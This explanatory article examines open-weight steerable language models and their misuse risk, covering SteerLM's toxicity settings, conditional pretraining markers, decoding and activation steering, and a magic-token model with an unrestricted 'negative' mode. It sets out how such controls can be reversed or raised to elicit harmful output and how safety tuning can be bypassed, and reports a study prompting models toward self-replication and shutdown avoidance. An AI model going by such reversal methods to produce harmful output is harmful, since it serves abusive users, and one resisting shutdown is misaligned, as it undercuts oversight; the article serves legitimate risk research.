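# Open steerable models and the misuse risk of releasing them

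## What is an open steerable model, and what is it compared with?

An open steerable model is a language model that anyone can download and whose behaviour users can set along named attributes, such as humour, verbosity or toxicity, each time they run it. Most of these attributes are harmless, but a few are harm attributes, meaning that a high value makes harmful output more likely. Once a developer has published the model, nobody can withdraw those controls. How much that matters depends on what people could already do with other downloadable models.

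In 2023, the chipmaker NVIDIA published a model of this kind, *SteerLM Llama-2 13B*, which has 13 billion parameters and builds on Meta's earlier model Llama 2. The sample code on its download page puts a line of seven settings just before the answer. Quality and helpfulness are set to 9, and the other five, including toxicity and violence, are set to 0. A user who wants more toxic answers can change `toxicity:0` to `toxicity:9`, the top of the scale, and run the code again.

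Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) kept this control on purpose in *SteerLM*. They say it can be used to write dialogue for game characters who are supposed to be unpleasant, and for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They concede that malicious users might exploit the feature, and suggest withholding some of the attributes from users who have not shown an acceptable reason for wanting them. That could work on a server the developer runs, but it would not stop a person who has the model on their own machine from typing any number into the line.

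Dong and colleagues left out some attributes, including hate speech. They judged a control for it useless because they would always want it switched off. But the prompt line for a later model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-4k-SteerLM*, has seventeen attributes that the user can set from 0 to 4, including hate speech and sexual content.

### From base model to download

Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting what comes next. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it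 may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as a web page might.

Instruction tuning trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what a user asks. Safety tuning trains it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Both are forms of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including to train the model against the developer's intentions.

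A developer who keeps a model's weights private can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but loses these controls by publishing the weights (open weights). Websites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Filters shipped with the weights offer little protection because users can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

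### Four kinds of release

A steerable model with a toxicity control is one of several things a developer might publish, and the harmful behaviour is located in a different place in each.

| What the developer publishes | Where the harmful behaviour lies | What a user does to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unlabelled: mixed in with everything else the model learned | Write an opening passage that harmful text would naturally follow |
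| Safety-tuned model | Suppressed: still present behind the refusals | Find a prompt that gets past the refusals, fine-tune them away, or download a copy that somebody else has altered |
| Steerable model with a harm attribute | Labelled: tied to a named control | Change the value |
| Model trained on filtered data | Absent, as far as the filter caught it | Train the material back in, or supply it in the prompt |

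The difference between unlabelled and labelled has an exact form. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, imagine training text that comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A base model has no information about the source except the text so far, so its prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a weighted average over the two:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

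The last factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and whoever writes the context can change it. A few Reddit-like sentences are enough to make the output more like Reddit. If the developer instead trains the model with the source supplied as a label, this factor is no longer needed, because the user states the source and the model predicts p(next token | context, source) directly. The label is a harm attribute when it distinguishes civil from abusive text instead of Wikipedia from Reddit.

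The user of a base model has to steer it through the wording of the prompt, and base models respond to that less reliably than tuned ones. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, on 76 scenarios designed to draw out conduct such as self-replication or avoiding shutdown. A short suffix on the prompt either encouraged that conduct or forbade it, and another language model judged the answers. The 30-billion-parameter base model showed the conduct in 60% of usable answers with the encouraging suffix and 25% with the forbidding one. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 82% and 3%.

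The test was small, with 76 scenarios and an automatic judge, and those scenarios are far from abuse or crime. But the gap is very large, and its direction doesn't quite fit the table above. The tuned model was easier to push into bad behaviour than the base model, and it refused on safety grounds in only about 13% of cases under the encouraging suffix. For some kinds of behaviour, an ordinary sentence in the prompt already does much of what a built-in control would do.

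Steerable models no longer depend on a short list of attributes chosen by hand. Castillo and colleagues released Mancelle-3B, a model with 844 built-in controls derived from patterns found automatically inside another language model. A user can describe the wanted behaviour in one sentence, and the software translates it into settings. The aim is to let users describe any target and steer towards or away from it. Because the controls cover such a broad range, developers who want to exclude a particular harm have to deliberately find and remove the relevant controls.

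The best-known example of removing harmful material before training comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that excluded documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach the material back for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had tended to fail within several hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody put it in the prompt.

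### Easy to switch on, and harmful once on

Calling the toxicity control a "one-line setting" can mean that switching it takes one line, or that one line is enough to produce something seriously harmful. People move from one claim to the other without noticing, though the evidence for each is quite different.

Anyone can check the claim about ease by reading the sample code. The change is one line, though the user must first install two NVIDIA software packages and start a local server, which excludes many people. Testing the claim about harm requires experiments in which someone turns the control up, measures how far the output changes, and then finds out whether the changed output could hurt anyone.

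The number in a toxicity label doesn't show how harmful a model's output will be. Dong and colleagues started from the Open Assistant dataset, a collection of conversations in which human raters had scored each response for toxicity between 0 and 1, and rescaled those scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. `toxicity:9` therefore means text resembling what those raters marked as most toxic, which might be vicious or merely rude. A control can be very easy to switch and have almost no effect, while a safety-tuned model that takes an afternoon of fine-tuning to corrupt might produce much more harmful text.

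### Abusive language and dangerous knowledge

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, and its capability is what it is able to do. Abusive language is mostly a matter of propensity, because a model trained on ordinary web text has already learned the words. Technical knowledge for a serious crime, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, is a matter of capability. A control can shift a model towards abuse it has already learned, but it cannot supply expertise that was never in the weights.

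For technical help, SteerLM Llama-2 13B and Mancelle-3B are worse than models that are already available. NVIDIA reports that its SteerLM model scored 8.15 for role-play but 3.0 for coding on MT-bench, a test that grades chat answers out of ten. With its toxicity setting at 9, the model might play a bully convincingly, but it would still be poor at writing malicious code. Mancelle-3B solved 14% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while an ordinary open-weight Qwen model of about the same size solved 69%.

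Refusal blurs the line between propensity and capability. Refusing is a propensity, but in a safety-tuned model it often blocks access to a capability. Suppose a developer trained a very able model with an "unfiltered" token that switched refusals off. The token would change only what the model tends to do, yet it would give the user access to everything the model knows. A toxicity control on a weak model is a poor guide to how dangerous such a token would be.

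The distinction also determines which evidence applies to which harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering for simpler propensities such as toxicity does not. Part of the reason may be that filtering helps more with some refusals than with others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise after filtering, because the model has still seen the same words in innocent contexts. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising it. That gives developers a reason to keep toxic text and label it, which creates a harm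 attribute.

The biology result is therefore not evidence that filtering could remove a toxicity mode just as durably, nor is a measured rise in insults evidence about weapons.

### Harm compared with what?

Marginal uplift is the harm a release makes possible beyond what the best available alternative already allows. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" in nearly the same sense, and warn that small increases can look acceptable one release at a time and still add up to a large one. The difference is hard to measure, and its size depends heavily on which alternative the release is compared with.

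For SteerLM, the obvious alternative is the Llama 2 base model, which Meta had already made widely available. NVIDIA states that it did no toxicity removal or alignment on that model. A person who wanted abusive text could therefore already download weights capable of producing it, although the behaviour was unlabelled, and NVIDIA added a convenient way to elicit it. The comparison would change if every other public model of similar quality had been safety-tuned and nobody had yet undone the tuning.

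Many people first think that a published toxicity control lowers the barrier for everyone, and they are partly right. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Using a documented control takes very little of either, so someone who would never fine-tune a model can still change the toxicity setting from 0 to 9.

Others say that releasing a steerable model changes nothing, because people can alter open weights anyway. Hoscilowicz similarly argues that if builders can easily steer an open-weight system, then for now malicious actors can steer it just as easily. On this view, the dangerous user is a determined one, who will fine-tune the model if it has no steering control and lose perhaps a day doing so.

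The two reactions are partly about different people, and each is fairly plausible for the people it concerns. They conflict over the casual user. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and using one takes no training skill. A toxicity control gives the bored teenager little if such a model is easy to find, easy to run and about as good as the original, but it gives that user something new if the altered copies are obscure or badly made.

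## How does a model acquire a setting for harmful output?

The most direct way to build a harm attribute is to label the training text so the model learns what kind of text goes with each label. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce did this on a large scale in *CTRL*, though their labels mostly identified where a text came from, not how harmful it was. Other methods work on existing models and need no labelled training.

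### What a label changes

CTRL, whose full weights Salesforce published, has 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 sections of the forum site Reddit. Keskar and colleagues cut the text into short sequences and put a control code, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews, at the front of each one. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learns p(x | c), the probability of the text given its code c, one token at a time:

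p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

Training adjusts the weights to maximize this probability across the corpus. Apart from the extra token at the front, this is ordinary pretraining. After training, the user picks the code. Given the opening words "A knife" and the code Horror, CTRL generated a scene with a scream and a giant spider. With the same words and the code Reviews, it generated a four-star review of some kitchen knives.

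Suppose the label marks harm instead of genre, and the corpus has 100 sentences, of which 95 are civil and 5 are abusive. A model that fits the unlabelled corpus perfectly will produce each sentence 1% of the time, so 5% of its output will be abusive. If we put "civil" or "abusive" in front of each sentence and train the model again, it will produce only the 95 civil sentences after "civil", and only the 5 abusive ones, each 20% of the time, after "abusive". The "abusive" label therefore raises the abusive share of the output from 5% to 100%, even though the model was trained on the same sentences.

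A user can partly steer a model trained without labels toward abusive output by choosing the prompt. If about 5% of the training sentences are abusive, and an opening phrase is 50 times as common in abusive sentences as in civil ones, then by Bayes' rule the model should continue that phrase abusively about 72% of the time. With a model trained on labelled sentences, the user can get abusive output by supplying the label, even when the opening is bland.

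A model learns to use the label because the label makes the next token easier to predict. In the toy corpus, knowing the label removes about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per sentence. Castillo and colleagues, who built the 844-control model Mancelle-3B, prove that in general the label lowers the minimum achievable loss by exactly the amount of information it adds to the preceding text. In a long abusive rant, the previous sentences already supply nearly all of that information, so the model gains little by using the label. To counter this, Castillo and colleagues cut their documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces to unrelated ones. The text before a join is then often misleading, while the label remains correct.

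Real labels usually come from an automatic classifier, which makes mistakes. If the classifier catches 90% of the abusive sentences in the toy corpus and wrongly flags 2% of the civil ones, the "abusive" pile will hold, on average, 4.5 abusive sentences and 1.9 civil ones, making it only 70% abusive. The "civil" pile will be more than 99% civil. When harmful text is rare, even a few false alarms greatly dilute the harmful label but barely affect the harmless one. The same training run can therefore produce an excellent "low toxicity" setting and a rather mediocre "high toxicity" setting.

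### The "good" and "bad" markers of 2023

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in labelling text by harm, described in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They wanted a less toxic model, and treated the harmful label as a by-product. They took 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens) from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They split these into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They added a marker meaning "good" to sentences with low enough toxicity scores and one meaning "bad" to the rest, but left a random 1% of sentences unmarked. They then trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on this text.

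They compared this conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering discards documents whose average score is too poor.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scoring sentences.
- Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, two methods from reinforcement learning, give better-scoring text more weight.

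Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. An attacker could still bring back some of the toxicity. The researchers had another language model write prompts likely to draw out offensive replies, keep the ones that worked and repeat the process for ten rounds. The most effective prompt against the standard model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. Scores were still rising after the tenth round.

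Korbak and colleagues argue for labelling toxic text rather than filtering it out, because filtering wastes data, which developers are already short of, and because less diverse data can make a model less robust and more biased. Labelling lets the model learn from a toxic sentence (its grammar, its facts, what people say in reply) without imitating it by default. Their results partly support this. Filtering was competitive with other methods at reducing unwanted text, but in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Conditional training did slightly better than standard training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

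The researchers did not measure what the model writes after the "bad" marker. Every sample began with the "good" marker, and in the toxicity tests they also set the probability of both markers to zero so that the model could not switch partway through. Anyone with a copy of the model could remove that block and start a sample with the "bad" marker.

The "bad" setting probably produces only mildly toxic text, because the threshold for marking a sentence "bad" was so low. It was an estimated probability of being toxic of about 0.00056, which is 25 times lower than the average for the standard model's output. Most sentences just above that threshold must be harmless. If half the corpus were marked "bad" and the corpus were about as toxic as the standard model's output, the text marked "bad" would average around 0.028, which is twice the standard model's average and still very mild. A developer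 who wanted a strong harmful setting would put the threshold much higher or use several levels, as NVIDIA did with SteerLM.

### Tagging since 2025

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM. They inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content at a random 5% of positions in each unsafe passage, rather than once at the start. The model therefore learns to predict the marker as well as to use it as context, and the marker's predicted probability serves as a running estimate of how close the text is to something unsafe.

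SafeLM's decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses that estimate. At each step, it generates several candidate continuations and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to be the next token. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates for the next step.

Maini and colleagues tested the safeguard after fine-tuning the model on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. With ordinary web data, 38.8% of harmful requests still succeeded. Rewriting unsafe text in an educational style and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered this to 20.0%, and the marker with its search method lowered it to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, the figure was about 30%. Korbak and colleagues had also found that labels worked better throughout pretraining than in a later stage, so the benefit of starting in pretraining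 doesn't depend on one model or one kind of marker.

Training only on the safest web text, with the harmful material left out altogether, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues attribute the increase to the model never having learned how to respond to such material.

A label can affect how harmful a model's output is even if the label doesn't mention harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models pretrained with the web address of each document. Starting generation from the address of English Wikipedia made their output less toxic. It also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, but by less. Presumably the address of a notoriously abusive forum would have the opposite effect if the corpus contained enough of its pages. A developer who labels text only by source, as Keskar and colleagues did, may therefore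 unintentionally create a rough toxicity control.

Mancelle-3B, from November 2026, differs from all of these in where the label goes. In CTRL, the code is a token in the same stream as the text, and later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues send the labels through a separate part of the network, which the text-writing part can read but not alter. They also label each segment of a document separately, marking some controls as present and others as absent, so the model learns from examples of both. When the user doesn't set the controls, the model predicts suitable settings for the next segment.

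The separation makes the setting hard to override. Castillo and colleagues steered models towards harmless concepts and had an automated attacker write suffixes to cancel the effect. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while an ordinary Qwen model steered by an instruction in its prompt kept 26%. They present this as protection against people who try to talk a model out of good behaviour. It would also make a harmful setting hard to counteract with a protective instruction, because the person running the downloaded model controls the setting, which takes precedence over the instruction.

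Labels like these take more computation to produce than a toxicity score. Korbak and colleagues considered the computation for their labelling small because the classifier can be far smaller than the model in training. Castillo and colleagues had to run another language model over the whole corpus to label the concepts in each segment. They kept this to between 5% and 10% of their computing budget by training on a small corpus nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to train without repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

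### Changing the probabilities as the model writes

Someone who has only an ordinary model can build a control at the point where it chooses the next token. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) do this in *PREADD*. Their method runs the model twice at every step, once on the user's text alone and once with an extra sentence in front. For toxicity, the extra sentence announces that the following text contains stereotypes, threats or profanity. The difference between the two predictions shows which tokens the sentence makes more likely:

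d = log p(token | sentence, text) − log p(token | text)

The method then multiplies this difference by a coefficient α and adds it to the original prediction:

new score = log p(token | text) + α × d

For example, an insult might have a probability of 2% without the toxic sentence in the prompt and 8% with it. Setting α = 0 leaves the probability at 2%, and α = 1 raises it to 8%, the same as adding the sentence to the prompt. With α = 2, the insult's weight rises to 32%, and with α = −1 it falls to 0.5% (both before rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one). The sign of α determines whether the toxic sentence makes the insult more or less likely.

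Pei and colleagues tested α = −1 on OPT-6.7B, an open-weight base model from Meta, using the 1,000 most toxic openings in a standard test set. Average toxicity fell from 0.375 to 0.299, and the share of continuations that human raters called toxic fell from 56% to 44%. Asking the model in plain words not to write anything toxic raised average toxicity to 0.441. This isn't very surprising, because a base model continues the text it is given, and the request was full of words about threats and profanity.

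The reductions in toxicity are modest, and stronger steering degrades the text. At α = −5, toxicity fell to 0.213, but perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model, rose to 198, from 69 at α = −1.

Pei and colleagues tried a positive α for sentiment, where both directions are harmless, but not for toxicity. With α = 2, the method turned positive openings of film reviews into negative reviews 63% of the time, compared with 17% for the unmodified model. It turned negative openings into positive reviews 62% of the time, compared with 14%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the method to increase toxicity, and even someone building the safe version has to write the toxic prompt first.

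### Adding a direction to the internal state

Activation steering intervenes earlier, inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. Adding that direction to the activations makes the concept more prominent in the output, and subtracting it usually makes the concept fade.

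Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use a current version of the technique in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. They start with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They run toxic text and comparable neutral text through the model and pick out the features that are more active on the toxic text. Combining these gives a single direction v of length one. During generation they replace the activation h at one middle layer with

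h + α × v

where α again sets the strength and the sign. The weights stay as they are, and no training takes place beyond that of the autoencoder.

The paper's own contribution is to apply the push only at randomly chosen tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, pushing at half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from pushing at every token, and fewer pushes generally did less damage to fluency. Increasing fear and sadness required pushing at a higher share of tokens, around 70%, to reach three quarters of the full effect.

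They acknowledge that the features they identified for reducing toxicity "could be steered in the opposite direction to elicit toxicity", and that all activation steering shares this problem. They also point out that the method needs access to the model's activations and a trained autoencoder, so it creates no new attack on systems that people can reach only through a company's server. That is a fair defence for closed models, but every user of an open-weight model has access to its activations, and for some model families they can download the autoencoder too. Castillo and colleagues, for example, used a ready-made one for Google's Gemma 3.

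### Running a control backwards

To reduce toxicity with any of these methods, a developer must first specify what toxicity is by collecting examples, training on a label or writing a prompt. Using the same specification to increase toxicity then takes little extra work.

| Control | How its authors turned harm down | What should turn it up | What they tested upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" and "bad" markers (Korbak and colleagues) | Start from "good" | Start from "bad" | Nothing |
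| Unsafe-content marker (Maini and colleagues) | Discard continuations likely to lead to the marker | Keep those and discard the others | Nothing |
| Contrasting prompts (Pei and colleagues) | Negative α | Positive α | Sentiment |
| Activation steering (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Steer away from the toxic features | Reverse the sign | Fear and sadness |

None of the four teams measured increased toxicity. The sentiment and emotion results make it likely that the upward direction works in general, but they don't measure how well it works for abuse.

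There is some reason to expect the two directions to differ in strength. In the toy corpus, the unlabelled model is abusive 5% of the time, so a control can remove at most 5 percentage points of abuse but could add as many as 95. But text tends to become incoherent sooner when the push is upwards. Pei and colleagues found that strengths beyond about 2.5 often produced nonsense, mainly when steering towards an attribute. Castillo and colleagues used activation steering to push a small model towards the concept of rental services. When they asked it about drawers for clothes, it repeated the word "rental" over and over. A toxicity direction turned up too far might likewise produce a string of swear words rather than a usable threat.

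Even the sign of a steering direction can be misleading. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that line up well with examples of a concept but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. A user who relies on the sign of such a direction will get the opposite of what they expected, but they can still use it to promote or suppress the concept, and they will learn which sign does which by trying it.

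A more serious obstacle is that some behaviours have no good direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares many pairs of examples, one showing the behaviour and one not. Steering tends to work when the difference points the same way in each pair, but when the differences scatter, a single direction summarises them poorly and steering is unreliable. The size of the difference seems to matter much less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the two sets of examples lie and how well steering works. So a developer can't infer from a clean separation between toxic and civil text that a control will be strong enough to increase or reduce toxicity.

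Some controls have no harmful opposite. Suppose a developer trains the toy model on its 100 unlabelled sentences and then adds a token that makes it refuse to answer. Without the token, the model is still abusive 5% of the time. Neither setting makes it more abusive than the original, because the developer never trained it with labels that distinguish abusive sentences from civil ones. Publishing this control therefore gives a malicious user nothing beyond the ordinary model.

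That holds only if the token adds refusals. If the model refuses by default and the token turns refusals off, the developer has built the "unfiltered" mode. Even if the token only adds refusals, a person with the weights could in principle reverse its effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without it and applying Pei and colleagues' formula with a negative α. This would push refusals below their normal rate, which would matter for a model that often refuses without the token, but hardly at all for one that seldom does.

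In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) propose creating a more thorough asymmetry by changing what the model learns to write. Ordinary pretraining trains the model to predict every token. Their method keeps risky tokens in the text for the model to read but doesn't train it to predict them. It does train the model to predict the harmless text that follows, which the model can do well only by making some sense of the risky part. If an insult is followed by a moderator's reply, the model learns to produce the reply and not the insult.

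Wang and colleagues report that their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. This keeps much of what Korbak and colleagues wanted from labelling, without a "bad" marker that a user could select. However, it may not rule out activation steering. A model that can recognise toxicity must represent it somehow, and a user with the weights could look for that representation and amplify it. It is hard to guess how much abusive text the model would then produce, since it was trained so little to write any.

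## What happens when the harmful setting is turned on?

Two teams have built a harmful setting into a language model, turned it up and measured the result. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA found that moving SteerLM's toxicity setting from 0 to 9 made the answers slightly more toxic on average. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that switching tokens raised the share of harmful answers from 0.6% to 67.8%. The teams trained their settings differently and counted different things as harm, so their results can't be compared directly.

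### How SteerLM learned its toxicity scale

SteerLM applies conditional training after pretraining. The model learns to write answers that match a row of scores, and Dong and colleagues taught it to do so in four steps:

1. They trained a scoring model on the 48,800 conversations of the Open Assistant dataset. Human raters had given each answer 13 labels, of which the team kept seven. The scoring model reads a question and an answer and predicts the seven scores.
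2. They used the scoring model to label more conversations, including 348,600 from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic that had no such scores. They also preferred its predictions to the original human scores, because different raters apply different standards.
3. They fine-tuned a base model to predict each token of an answer from the question, the scores and the tokens so far.
4. They had this new model answer the training questions with quality set to 9, scored its answers with the scoring model, and fine-tuned again on those answers and scores.

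The toxicity scale exists because the team kept bad answers in the training data, whereas developers usually fine-tune only on good ones. Adding the labels raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 80% of ChatGPT 3.5's score to 96%. But Dong and colleagues credit most of that gain to the quality label, so a SteerLM without a toxicity label would probably have been about as good.

The fourth step may even have weakened the effect of high toxicity settings. It trained the model only on score combinations with a quality of 9, and few abusive answers are likely to have received that score.

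### The toxicity test

Dong and colleagues tested the setting on 100 conversations from an Anthropic collection in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, drawn at random from the group with the worst answers. They gave the opening message of each to a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM at four toxicity settings and scored the replies with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier.

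| Model and setting | Mean Perspective score |
|---|---|
| SteerLM, toxicity 0 | 0.063 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 3 | 0.086 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 6 | 0.096 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.066 |

A Perspective score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The highest setting raised the mean score by 64%, but only to 0.104, because the mean started so low. At that level, roughly nine in ten readers would still not call a typical reply toxic.

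Dong and colleagues report only the means, so a few very bad replies could account for the rise. The mean would rise by the same amount if all 100 replies became a little ruder, or if five jumped from 0.06 to 0.88 and the other 95 stayed the same. The difference matters because someone who wants abuse can generate many replies and keep the worst.

Perspective also measures a reply's tone much better than its consequences. People who try to provoke a model often ask for help with something dangerous or illegal, and polite, accurate instructions would score close to zero. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the toxicity setting made SteerLM more willing to help with such requests. It could have, because the toxicity label covers more than rudeness. NVIDIA's definition for a later scoring model, *Llama2-13B-SteerLM-RM*, includes vulgar, harmful and potentially biased answers.

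More than half of the rise in toxicity came between settings 0 and 3, and the last three steps added less than 0.01. By contrast, when Dong and colleagues asked SteerLM for a joke, at humour settings of 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one. That is a single prompt, but it suggests that this kind of training can make a model's behaviour change sharply between settings. The toxicity setting may have been weak because the training data contained few very toxic answers.

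The other settings may also have limited the model's toxicity. If Dong and colleagues left them at their defaults, they asked for an answer with toxicity 9, quality 9, violence 0 and inappropriateness 0, which is nearly contradictory. They report no test with all the harm attributes raised together.

The model they tested also differs from the 13-billion-parameter one that people can download, NVIDIA's *SteerLM-llama2-13B*. The downloadable model has a third harm attribute, "not_appropriate", besides toxicity and violence. Its download page gives scores for areas such as writing and mathematics, but no measurement of toxicity at any setting. The 48.1 GB file was still online more than two years after NVIDIA uploaded it.

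### One model with three modes

Si and colleagues at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing wanted a single model that could switch between three modes. In positive mode it answers constructively and within a safety policy. In negative mode it answers without restrictions, and in refusing mode it declines anything risky. A short random string in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) selects the mode. Si and colleagues call these strings magic tokens.

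They started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that already has safety training. For each of about 11,000 English prompts from a public safety dataset, they had the model write three answers, one for each mode. They then fine-tuned the same model with the standard training objective on all the answers, each paired with the string for its mode, and mixed in about 40,000 ordinary chat examples to keep it fluent.

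Si and colleagues prompted the ordinary public model, Qwen3-8B, to write the harmful training answers, without help from a stronger or uncensored model. It produced a usable set of three answers for 10,977 of the 11,010 questions. Some of those questions may have been harmless, so this isn't a success rate for harmful requests. But it suggests that the fine-tuning taught the model little or nothing new about how to cause harm, and mainly tied behaviour it already had to a token.

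Si and colleagues then tested each mode on five English sets of questions, most of them risky. The table gives the average across the five sets.

| Mode | Harmful answers | Safe, constructive answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6% | 95.8% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 67.8% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 0.0% | 11.4% | 88.6% |

These figures come from the team's own classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 answers. The classifier counts an answer as harmful if the answer contains a safety risk or violation. This measure is closer to what people fear than a Perspective score, but it doesn't show that the advice would work. An 8-billion-parameter model could easily write confident but wrong instructions for a crime.

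The negative mode gave harmful answers most often on HarmBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests, at a rate of 87%. The lowest rate, 50%, was on XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe questions with 250 safe ones that sound alarming. On the unsafe questions alone, the rate was 71%. Si and colleagues conclude that the mode is harmful in response to risky questions rather than indiscriminately.

Their own numbers make this doubtful. Half of the 450 answers, or 225, were harmful. Of these, 142 were replies to the 200 unsafe questions (71%), so the other 83 must have been replies to the 250 safe ones, about a third of which got a harmful answer. Someone who left the mode on for everyday use would soon get harmful answers to safe questions.

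The choice of mode affects an answer from its first token. Si and colleagues measured how distinct the model's predictions for that token were across harmful, safe and refusing answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The three-mode model scored 0.131 and the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 0.033. They take this as evidence of robust, well-separated behaviour, which seems too strong because 0.131 is still low and they measured the ordinary model in its single default mode, where there was less to separate.

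### How much the token changed

The negative mode's 67.8% needs to be compared with results for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Si and colleagues also tested that model on three of the same question sets, but they judged its answers differently, by a majority vote of three publicly available safety classifiers. The figures in the two columns are therefore only roughly comparable.

| Question set | Ordinary Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers | Negative mode, harmful answers |
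|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1% | 87% |
| S-Eval, plain questions | 19% | 65% |
| S-Eval, with jailbreaks | 42% | 70% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its refusals. The gap between the columns is very large for HarmBench's direct requests and much smaller for requests that already include a jailbreak. On WildJailbreak, another set of jailbreaks, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers 69% of the time without any special mode. The token mostly saves users from having to find a jailbreak, so it matters most to people who wouldn't know how to find one.

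Without the token, the harmful training did surprisingly little damage. Si and colleagues tested a variant trained on American and Chinese safety policies together. They gave 2 points for a safe and constructive answer, 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum. On the English questions, the model scored 97.45 with the positive token, 93.97 with no system prompt and 90.83 with a random token. Because a refusal loses half as many points as a harmful answer, a score of 90.83 means that at most 9.2% of the answers were harmful, and the true share could be much lower.

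Si and colleagues attribute the good result without a valid token to Qwen3-8B's existing safety training. That can't fully explain it, because the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored only 78.29. The thousands of constructive answers must also have improved the model's default behaviour. As long as the tokens stayed secret, a person who downloaded such a model would get something safer than the original.

### What Si and colleagues published

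Si and colleagues provide the training and evaluation scripts, a sample of the data and the two safety policies in their public code repository, *LLMs Safety Control*. They withheld the three-mode model because of the risks of its negative mode, and released TinyR1-Safety-8B instead. Its users choose between a positive, a refusing and a general-purpose mode by putting a plain sentence in the system prompt.

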